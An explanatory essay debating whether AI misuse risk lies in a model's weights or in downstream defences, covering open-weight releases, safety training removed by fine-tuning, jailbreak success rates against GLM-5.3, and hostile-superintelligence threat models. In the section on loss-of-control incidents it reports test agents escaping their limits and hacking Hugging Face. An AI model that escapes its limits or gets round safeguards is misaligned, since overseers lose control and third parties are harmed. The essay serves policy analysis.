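# Hazardous knowledge and capability in AI model weights

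## Model weights, misuse and the steps between a model and harm

Researchers disagree about where to defend against the misuse of AI. Some argue that safety depends on where and how people use a model, so defences belong where harm would occur, such as at a laboratory supplier's order desk or on a bank's network. Others reply that some dangers, including weapons expertise and the ability to hack without human help, lie in the model itself and matter most where no later barrier can stop an attacker.

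Engineering has a similar split. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), of the University of York, use "downstream" for the older practice of judging a machine in the place where it will work. The same humanoid robot, for example, poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. They use "upstream" for the newer practice of testing what a general-purpose model can do before anyone knows who will use it or for what. To follow either side, a reader needs to know what a model physically is and what has to happen between its output and an injury.

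### What the weights are

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. A user's text enters the network as numbers, every layer transforms them, and the weights determine the output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

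Developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeated correction, in which an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's connections when it makes a mistake, to improve the next attempt. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run this process over billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

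Model weights acquire knowledge as a by-product of training to predict text. A network predicts the next word of a chemistry textbook more accurately if its weights capture some chemistry, and it continues a computer program better if they capture something of how to program. Both facts and skills therefore end up in the same numbers. A developer cannot open the file and find the paragraph about door locks, because the information is spread across a great many connections. This makes removing it a research problem.

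In a second stage, called fine-tuning, developers train the network further on a smaller, more specific body of material. They may show it examples of the answers they want, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. This takes much less computing than pre-training. Hospitals use it to adapt general models to X-ray images, and companies use it to teach chatbots to refuse requests for help with a bomb. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again for any purpose.

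Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying one costs almost nothing because the finished model is a file. At one or two bytes per weight, 3 trillion weights take up three to six terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. Running a model of that size is harder because it needs a rack of expensive chips, though users can rent these from a cloud company. Smaller models need far less hardware. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models in the field within a year or less.

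### Who holds the weights

The weights of a hosted model stay on its provider's servers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The provider can monitor this traffic, close the accounts of people who make harmful requests, retrain the model for every user at once, and decide who gets access. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete software attacks by itself. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

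With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, the developer gives up all of those controls. It does not see what people ask. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models come with "no undo button". Sites that host downloads, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this puts off many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy that somebody else has kept. The US House Homeland Security Committee, in a November 2026 report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that people can also adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin.

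Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's Llama models were used in Chinese military work, which the licence expressly forbade.

An open-weight model is released with its weights, but the term "open-source" properly covers the training code and data as well. The software foundation Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the full recipe for its data. The distinction matters less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model.

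There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can examine the model properly, small organisations can adapt it to languages that no large company serves, and hospitals can use it while keeping patient records on their own machines. Mozilla gives the example of a farmer in East Africa who points a phone at a cassava leaf and gets a diagnosis offline, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

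Between fully closed and open-weight models, there are several levels of access. Some providers offer only an app, others let outside programs send requests, and a few let customers fine-tune a model that never leaves the provider's servers. Theft of a hosted model can be worse than an open-weight release, since the thief obtains a stronger model and is accountable to nobody. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

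### Capability, behaviour and filters

A model's capability is what it can do, and how well, under given conditions. Its behaviour is what it tends to do when asked, which often differs from what it can do. Suppose a developer trains a model on data that includes locksmiths' manuals, then fine-tunes it to decline any question about opening locks. The fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour but does not necessarily change its capability, so a user who words the question cleverly or fine-tunes the model again may still get the full contents of a manual.

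Filters are pieces of software, separate from the model, that check a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system of several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

The difference matters when someone downloads the weights. Filters stay on the provider's servers or come as optional extras that the new owner can leave switched off. Refusals are included in the download because fine-tuning built them into the weights, but further fine-tuning can remove them. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese model, costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The US standards institute NIST (2026), assessing the model's predecessor GLM-5.2, noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines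 can get around its safeguards however robust they are. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

Fasano and colleagues give an example of models with a similar capability behaving differently. They judged GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, to be strong at building complete attacks on its own. But in their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against the Claude models that had safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the tests, which is reason for some caution about the size of the difference, but its direction fits what NIST found about open-weight models in general.

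A hazard in the weights is a dangerous capability that anyone who holds the weights can use, regardless of any filters the provider placed around the model. A model without such a capability has no hazard of this kind, however badly it behaves, while a polite and well-guarded model may have a large one.

### From intention to harm

Even when a hazard is large, an attacker must get through several stages before causing harm, and something can go wrong at each. A theft from a garden shed illustrates these stages.

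| Stage | The thief | How a model could help | What could stand in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Picks a shed and identifies the lock | Explains how that lock works | Refusals, filters, a provider who notices the questions |
| Acquiring means | Buys picks and a practice lock | Lists the tools and where to buy them | A seller who checks buyers |
| Production or access | Practises until the lock opens reliably | Coaches the thief, or makes the practice unnecessary | The difficulty of the skill |
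| Delivery | Goes to the shed at night and opens it | Steers a robot that does the picking | A better lock, an alarm, a neighbour |
| Effect | Rides away on the owner's bicycle | Hardly at all | A second lock on the bicycle, a serial number |

Every row after the first is a downstream barrier, something an attacker must still get past once the model has produced its output. Refusals and filters come earlier, between the attacker and the output. When a provider publishes the weights, those earlier defences disappear or become easy to remove, while the downstream barriers stay the same. Much of the dispute is about how effective the downstream barriers are.

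The answer depends on what kind of help the model gives. Written instructions help the thief plan and perhaps buy equipment, but the thief still has to learn by feel how hard to press when picking the lock, which takes many failed attempts. A model that watched through a camera and corrected the thief's grip would shorten that practice, and a lock-picking robot would make it unnecessary. The robot's owner would not need to know anything about locks, and the only remaining obstacles would be whatever else protects that particular shed that night.

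Different weapons involve the same general steps between a model and harm, but the barriers vary greatly. Making a nuclear weapon requires material that governments guard, whereas an attack on a computer network may not require any physical material that could be secured.

The table follows reasoning familiar to safety engineers. McDermid and colleagues describe how designers arrange a system so that no single fault can cause an accident, which means that several protections must fail before anyone is harmed. Designers worry most about common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a flood, disables several protections together. A long chain of barriers is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the barriers are independent. In the shed example, a robot that could both pick locks and evade alarms would weaken two of the protections in the table.

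### How far open-weight models trail

In late 2026, the strongest publicly available models are hosted, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured this gap in days, using an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available hosted model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest score overall, at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

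Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by one day each day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Lags for earlier flagship releases were similar, ranging from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

Other measures give different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had overtaken every hosted rival except Claude Opus 5.5 on one widely read index, twelve days before its weights were due. The choice of tests evidently shifts the result by months.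 All these figures also exclude models that companies have not released. Raschka allows that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case open-weight models are further behind the laboratories' best models than public comparisons show.

For misuse, open-weight models' lag behind hosted ones on the dangerous task matters more than their lag in general ability. In hacking, the lag seems to be longer. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint team from the British and American government institutes, found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored well below the newest hosted models on preliminary hacking tests in July. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier.

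The House committee objects that nobody can any longer assume a safe six-month lead in this field. It cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 is comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. That lag of about five months puts the committee closer to Epoch AI than the committee's wording suggests. By September, anyone could download a kind of hacking ability that Anthropic had held back from general release in the spring.

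## The view that safety depends on context and defences belong outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest case for downstream defence. Narayanan is a professor, and Kapoor is a doctoral candidate and a senior fellow at Mozilla. They have developed the case in a series of essays since early 2024 and revised parts of it as models improved.

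### Why a model cannot tell good uses from bad

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing who will use it, where and for what. In their view, two efforts under way in early 2024 made the mistake of assuming otherwise. AI companies were spending heavily on red teaming, which means trying to make one's own model misbehave before someone else does, and policymakers were looking for an amount of training computation above which a model would count as risky.

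Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a harmful link or attachment and a reason to open it. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the attacker never has to show the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

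The phishing request differs from a jailbreak, which uses a trick of wording to get a model to break its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that developers may one day fix jailbreaks, but the phishing request breaks no rule, so even a perfectly obedient model would carry it out. A strictly truthful model could also help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries and add the misleading frame afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed about fifty times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

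Their bioterrorism example combines two arguments. The first is that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result. The second is that safety depends on context, since most of what a would-be attacker would ask is ordinary synthetic biology. A model guaranteed never to help an attacker would therefore have to refuse every bioengineer. The first argument may hold up less well over time, because how hard the later steps are for someone with a good model is an empirical question, and the answer can change with the next model. The second is more durable, because greater knowledge of biology does not help a model identify who is asking.

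The context argument, though, is about how a model behaves when it refuses requests. It shows that a model cannot tell good users from bad ones, but not that the model must have the dangerous capability. A model that had never learned something could not provide it to anyone, whatever the context, so good users would go without it too. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to that remedy a year later, mainly because of what defenders would lose.

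### What they recommended and what they conceded

Narayanan and Kapoor made four recommendations. Defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses do. Anyone judging a release should ask how much risk it adds to what already exists. Red teams should assume that people can misuse any model, and find out what attackers will soon be able to do, to give defenders early warning. Outsiders should lead that work, because a developer that builds the strongest attack it can may discover a danger it cannot fix, and would then be releasing the model knowing about the danger.

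Some proponents of this view illustrated the last point with OpenAI's early study of biological threats. The study compared what people could find out with a language model and with the internet alone, and they considered it better than earlier studies that had no such baseline. It did not examine whether a model would help anyone get a laboratory, reagents or equipment. These proponents were also wary of outside testers, because much of the evidence on biological risk had come from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations.

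Narayanan and Kapoor granted exceptions. They held that a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and they put reproducing memorised copyrighted text in the same class. They also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example in a footnote after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. Developers who want to prevent such images have to block all nudes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is worthwhile, whereas blocking all emails would be absurd.

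That footnote implies that a model's ignorance of context does not settle whether to restrict it. The decision also depends on how much legitimate use a blanket restriction would block. A restriction on email would block nearly all of it, but a restriction on some narrow piece of weapons expertise might block very little. In that case, the reasoning that justifies blocking nudes would also justify blocking that expertise.

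They also conceded that hosted models have an advantage. A provider can review an account's history, which may contain hundreds of requests, and can sometimes match it to an attack that has already happened. This is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. They could not say how well this worked in practice, because companies published so little about it. They also acknowledged that downstream defence imposes "a great cost on the rest of society", and that the law had no means of making developers pay their share.

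### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for estimating how much risk a release adds. Its 25 authors included Narayanan, critics of the AI industry, and staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which both have a stake in open-weight models. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from hosted models or older technology, such as web search. They applied the framework's six steps to two kinds of misuse and got very different results.

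| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software already allow it |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
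| What open-weight models add | No known case of an attacker succeeding with one | Users can tune a model to one person's face; victims have come forward |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same tools and know their own systems better | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in them; the balance with attackers holds | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

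The paper judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. It considered it too late to stop the image models from spreading, and recommended targeting the specially tuned versions and the images themselves. It also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. It described those studies as insufficient to show that open-weight models had raised the risk, but did not call them wrong.

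The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model. It came with the condition that the assumptions in the last row still held. GLM-5.3 and its hacking ability came later, so the 2024 result should not be cited as a description of current models. The framework can still be used, because the same steps would give a different answer with today's facts.

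Kapoor and colleagues note that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks, so it is not enough to decide whether to release a model, and that it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. The result also depends on the baseline. If each new model is compared only with the one before, ten releases can each add little enough risk to pass the test but together add a great deal. An analyst can avoid this by measuring from a fixed date or from a world without AI models, but the framework does not specify which baseline to use.

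### Defending the attack surface

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) sets out the general position behind these arguments. It treats AI as a technology comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects may be very large but which people can and should keep under control. On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor return to the example of phishing. An attacker scans social media, picks targets, writes the messages and uses the stolen passwords. No single step looks malicious. The sequence is an attack because of how the attacker has joined the steps together, and that information is in the attacker's own code, which the model has no access to.

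Proponents of this view oppose giving the model more context, such as the user's personal data or search history. They argue that this would break a basic rule of computer security, that each component should have access only to what it needs, and would create a new store of private data to steal. They would rather strengthen the places where an attacker has to act, which they call downstream attack surfaces. For phishing, these include the mail filter, the browser, the operating system and employees with some training. For biological weapons, they name the points where people buy and suppliers screen materials.

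The essay also opposes "forgetting" techniques, which would strip a model of skills that have both good and bad uses. It argues that if developers make models useless at finding bugs in critical software, defenders lose the tool while determined attackers train their own. Google had already built language models into the software it uses to test open-source code. The argument is persuasive for hacking, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. It applies less well to weapons expertise, because a hospital can treat patients without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous, though some vaccine researchers may need that knowledge.

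Narayanan and Kapoor class forgetting, along with export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models, as nonproliferation, meaning any policy that tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think it is brittle. If everyone depends on a few permitted models, one flaw affects everyone, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A single leak also removes the main defence if that defence is that attackers don't have the model.

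Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Many of their proposals would be useful whatever happens with AI, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They place open-weight releases in a separate group of measures that promote resilience if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course. They do not base the decision on multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the harm it would cause, because they regard such probabilities as guesswork.

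### The reply to Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (6 May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson called the 2025 essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI and then asked what would follow if it was wrong. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson concluded that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation to keep some products off the market. They replied later that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which Columbia University's Knight Institute published.

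Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so they proposed three criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people on the basis of predicted harm, especially where a milder remedy exists. It is also more extraordinary if it burdens people who are not themselves doing the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse, or if it bypasses ordinary law-making, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these criteria a measure meets, the stronger its justification must be. By this standard, they consider chip export controls modest and voluntary pre-release testing milder still. A ban on publishing certain weights would meet the first two criteria even if a legislature passed it after full debate, so it would need strong justification, but the standard does not rule it out.

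Kapoor and Narayanan cite nuclear weapons as a case where extraordinary intervention partly worked. That intervention required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make or obtain. They see no equivalent for AI, because the methods are public, rival states can catch up within months, and models that anyone can use trail the best by "at most a few months". Some measured lags are longer, but not by enough to undermine this argument. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies too had given up on keeping offensive hacking tools from adversaries.

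If restriction causes a delay of only months, they argue, governments that insist on it will have to keep extending it, from chips to open-weight models to ordinary access over the internet. They offer two precedents for restraint. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, sought a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. Court rulings and executive decisions undid most of this, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

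Encryption and bomb instructions support different conclusions. Encryption protects far more people than it shields from the police, so it resembles a tool for finding software flaws. Bomb instructions have few such benefits, and Congress chose to punish people who meant to help a crime. That works only if someone can identify the person who passed on the instructions and show what that person intended, which is difficult when a stranger downloads a model and runs it in private. The paper also mentions, as a precedent on the other side, that dynamite attacks helped expand FBI surveillance, which Americans accepted.

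Their favourite evidence for resilience is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have been better than people at finding flaws and free to download. Defenders used them on their own systems, and software became safer. The early internet was less secure, and the authors recall fifteen-year-olds knocking major shopping sites offline.

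They concede that resilience is hard to achieve because it needs legislatures, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies to act together. They say that the US government is bad at this kind of work and has done little of it so far. A critic could object that these defences offer no protection if nobody builds them. Their answer is that restriction without resilience only postpones the damage and makes it worse when it comes. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that the effort to keep models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from repairing infrastructure.

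### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training models to refuse some requests reduces harmful output and slows down casual wrongdoers. They also accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, that terrorists will find some use for language models, and that schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger in the meantime.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case depends so much on conditions they state that it is fairly clear what would weaken it. They opposed restricting hacking capabilities "unless this offense-defense balance changes", that is, unless attackers came to gain more than defenders. In September, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that AI agents, models that carry out tasks themselves, may plausibly upset that balance. They were responding to incidents in which agents being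 tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their limits; hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. They admitted underestimating how quickly hacking ability could improve, and said cyberattack has "unique properties" that let agents carry it out on their own. They still want society to defend against specific risks one at a time.

The assumption that defenders will invest is also in doubt. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* found that, in the months since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, new models had sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought the cyber risks of AI began to materialise with a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October, but that the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working.

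The phishing argument is weaker in one respect for agents, because a model that runs a whole attack, from choosing the target to using the stolen password, processes the sequence of steps that the attacker's code once kept from it. That sequence still may not show whether the target hired the user to test its security. In biology, the view would be hard to maintain if models made the later steps easy, by supplying laboratory skill or by helping buyers get past a supplier's checks, because Narayanan and Kapoor want the defences at those steps.

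## The view that some dangers belong to the model itself

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who writes about law and AI, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought their essay made some important points and some mistaken ones. He argued that safety is sometimes a model property in the practical sense that intervening on the model itself is sometimes reasonable. Other safeguards, he thought, belong in the system around the model or in the setting where people use it. In his view, choosing the right place takes skill, and blanket statements that rule out either model-level safeguards or external ones do not help.

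Put that way, the disagreement is small. Narayanan and Kapoor start by presuming that defences belong outside the model, but they had already allowed a few exceptions. O'Keefe wants people to decide case by case.

Two weeks later, O'Keefe added that widespread access to "defense-dominant" technologies, which help defenders more than attackers, can still increase risk. For example, a tool that finds software flaws might make a thousand well-run banks safer but also help attackers ruin a rural hospital that hadn't used it. This possibility matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting hacking tools, which relies heavily on the balance between attack and defence.

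### What is left once the weights are public

The main reason to act on the model is that publishing its weights removes most of the alternatives. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this argument to criticise an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's defences include training models in good conduct, running classifiers that block answers about biological weapons, and keeping powerful AI away from dangerous people. All of these depend on a company holding the weights, but his nearly 20,000-word essay never mentions open models.

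To work on a stranger's own computer, a protection must be built into the model file before release and be harder to remove than refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by a large group that includes Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, found little research on safety tools made for open-weight models and listed 16 unsolved technical problems. Christ Church, Oxford, describes how one team filtered biology out of the training data so that the model would never learn what an attacker wanted.

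*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, distinguishes alignment from capability control, which people often conflate. Alignment means making a model act as people would want, which depends on context and preference. Capability control means setting hard limits that should hold even when someone deliberately tries to bypass them. Developers can set these limits through the training data, changes to the weights, or guardrails around the finished system. The paper recommends combining all three because each fails in different ways.

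Removing hazardous knowledge from a model sets a hard limit that does not depend on knowing who is asking, but it also denies that knowledge to people who would use it well. The limit may also fail if the model reconstructs what its developers removed by combining harmless pieces it learned separately.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) instead proposes supplying the missing context. A provider could check a user's employer or identity, much as a bank does with a new customer, and give a verified virologist answers that an anonymous user would not get. Verified credentials are harder to fake than a story typed into the chat. But these checks work only while the weights stay on the provider's servers, which is an argument for keeping some models hosted.

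### The case against releasing capable models

Some writers go further than O'Keefe and believe that nobody can safely release the weights of a sufficiently capable model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has used the recurring heading "Open Weights are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This" in his AI newsletter, although he followed it with "Unless, maybe? Hmm." in *AI #63*, from May 2024.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that the spread of AI systems with the skills of a good hacker or virologist would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They proposed a policy of nonproliferation in response.

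Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, and said in July 2026 that it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", a condition that treats danger as something a model has or lacks.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander calls open-weight AI "impossible to permanently align" but is neutral about a ban. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and governments to step in after the first serious incident, long before the internet could collapse. He admits that bioterrorism might be an exception. Attacks are rare and AI is advancing quickly, so models might go from slightly to enormously helpful to attackers without a small attack first to warn governments.

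In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. He still advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against releasing them, because outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep later, more powerful systems under control. He thinks release probably starts to do more harm than good at a higher level of capability, when models can greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive on their own, or speed up the development of biological weapons.

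A person can believe that a model carries a grave hazard and still oppose a ban, or at least not campaign for one.

### When the model is the attacker

In the summer of 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper concedes that monitoring and similar controls outside the model are valuable while AI is close to human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI stays as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to end up far beyond human ability.

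The group explains why the phishing defences would then fail with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Israel's Mossad spy agency and everyone else. A good password will stop everyone else. Ordinary computer security works because defenders know they can trust some people, attackers rarely spend as much as a state would, and hackers cannot overturn the legal system that protects their victims. None of these three conditions would hold against a hostile superintelligence. Spy agencies, which face opponents like Mossad, also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, and the group thinks AI developers need to worry about the loyalty of their models too.

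This is a strong argument for alignment, but it concerns a hostile model, as in the Mossad comparison, rather than a person misusing an obedient one, as in the phishing example. Accepting it does not commit anyone to a view on whether a model should know virology.

One of the group's members relies on later barriers to prevent misuse. The LessWrong post quotes an exchange in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, imagines terrorists building a biological weapon with an open model in 2028. He thinks government-controlled superintelligent systems would probably find them first. The post objects that this would require worldwide surveillance, which few AI leaders will defend in public and no country could set up alone.

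### The argument in steps

The argument for restricting capability can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model has a capability that is sufficient for grave harm once many people have it, because a few of them will want to use it.
2. Whoever holds the weights can use that capability, whatever safeguards the developer added.
3. No later barrier reliably stops them.
4. Therefore somebody must limit the capability, by keeping it out of the weights or by controlling who gets them.

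Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI is getting better at coding and science, that this could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that society is not currently set up to stop them reliably. She rejects the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the only remedy.

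She can do so consistently because her premise about later barriers includes the word "currently", and a barrier that is missing today might exist in two years. A supporter of restriction can reach the conclusion only by adding that nobody can build adequate barriers in time and that limiting the capability would work without unacceptable drawbacks.

What counts as "reliably" also depends on how much harm a single failure would do. A mail filter that stops 99 of every 100 phishing emails is a good one, since people can recover from the one that gets through, but the same success rate against engineered pandemics would be disastrous.

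Each step raises its own questions of fact or policy:

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. The capability is sufficient for grave harm | Does the model supply information, practical know-how, or the finished action? Can it teach the hands-on skill that weapons work requires? |
| 2. Whoever holds the weights can use it | Can developers keep the knowledge out of the weights, and how much retraining puts it back? |
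| 3. No later barrier reliably stops them | How strong are the barriers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons? Does anything material stand in a hacker's way? Can AI weaken several barriers at once? |
| 4. Somebody must limit the capability | If later barriers are good but imperfect, do catastrophic stakes justify another in the model? Can the law treat knowledge itself as dangerous? What would limits involve, and how long would they last? |

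### What a property of the model is

Philosophers call capabilities of this kind dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, called its manifestation, under certain conditions, called the stimulus. Sugar has a disposition to dissolve even while it sits dry in the bowl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a glass vase, which seems to be fragile because of its irregular atomic structure. The philosopher David Lewis included this kind of internal basis in his definition. As *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* summarises it, an object has a disposition if some intrinsic property of the object would cause the response.

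Packing a glass vase in foam makes it much less likely to break but leaves the glass just as fragile. A model's capability is similar, with the prompt as the stimulus, the output as the manifestation, and the weights corresponding to the glass's atomic structure. *AI as systems, not just models* compares a model to a car engine, which does nothing until somebody turns the key, but the engine has power even when the car is parked.

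When someone copies a model's weights, the provider's filters stay behind, while refusal training comes with the weights but can be removed.

Risk, by contrast, can change while a model's weights stay the same. Some philosophers argue that certain dispositions depend on an object's surroundings, and vulnerability is a good candidate. A village becomes less vulnerable when engineers build a flood wall upstream, even though nothing in the village has changed. The risk from a model can likewise fall when a bank repairs its software or a supplier starts checking its customers.

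The slogans "AI safety is not a model property" and "some dangers are in the model" can both be true, because the first is about risk and the second is about capability. People can reduce the risk by changing the model or its surroundings, and the right choice depends on how well each option works and what its drawbacks are.

However, people often describe capabilities in terms that include the surroundings. Saying that a model can shut down a power grid, unlike saying that it can find flaws in software, also describes the grid, and better engineering at the power company could make the claim false. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly treat human-level general intelligence as a joint property of a system and its environment in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay in Asterisk that they wrote with members of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Nicholas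 Carlini.

### Shared ground

Despite their opposing slogans, the two sides share a premise. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a prominent opponent of restriction, argued that nobody can guarantee that a full model is safe, because it is a general-purpose computing device. Mowshowitz makes nearly the same claim in his heading about open weights. They disagree mostly about which danger is worse. Howard feared what would happen if a few companies controlled the full models and everyone else had only limited access, so he wanted the models to be open. Mowshowitz feared what people would do with the full models.

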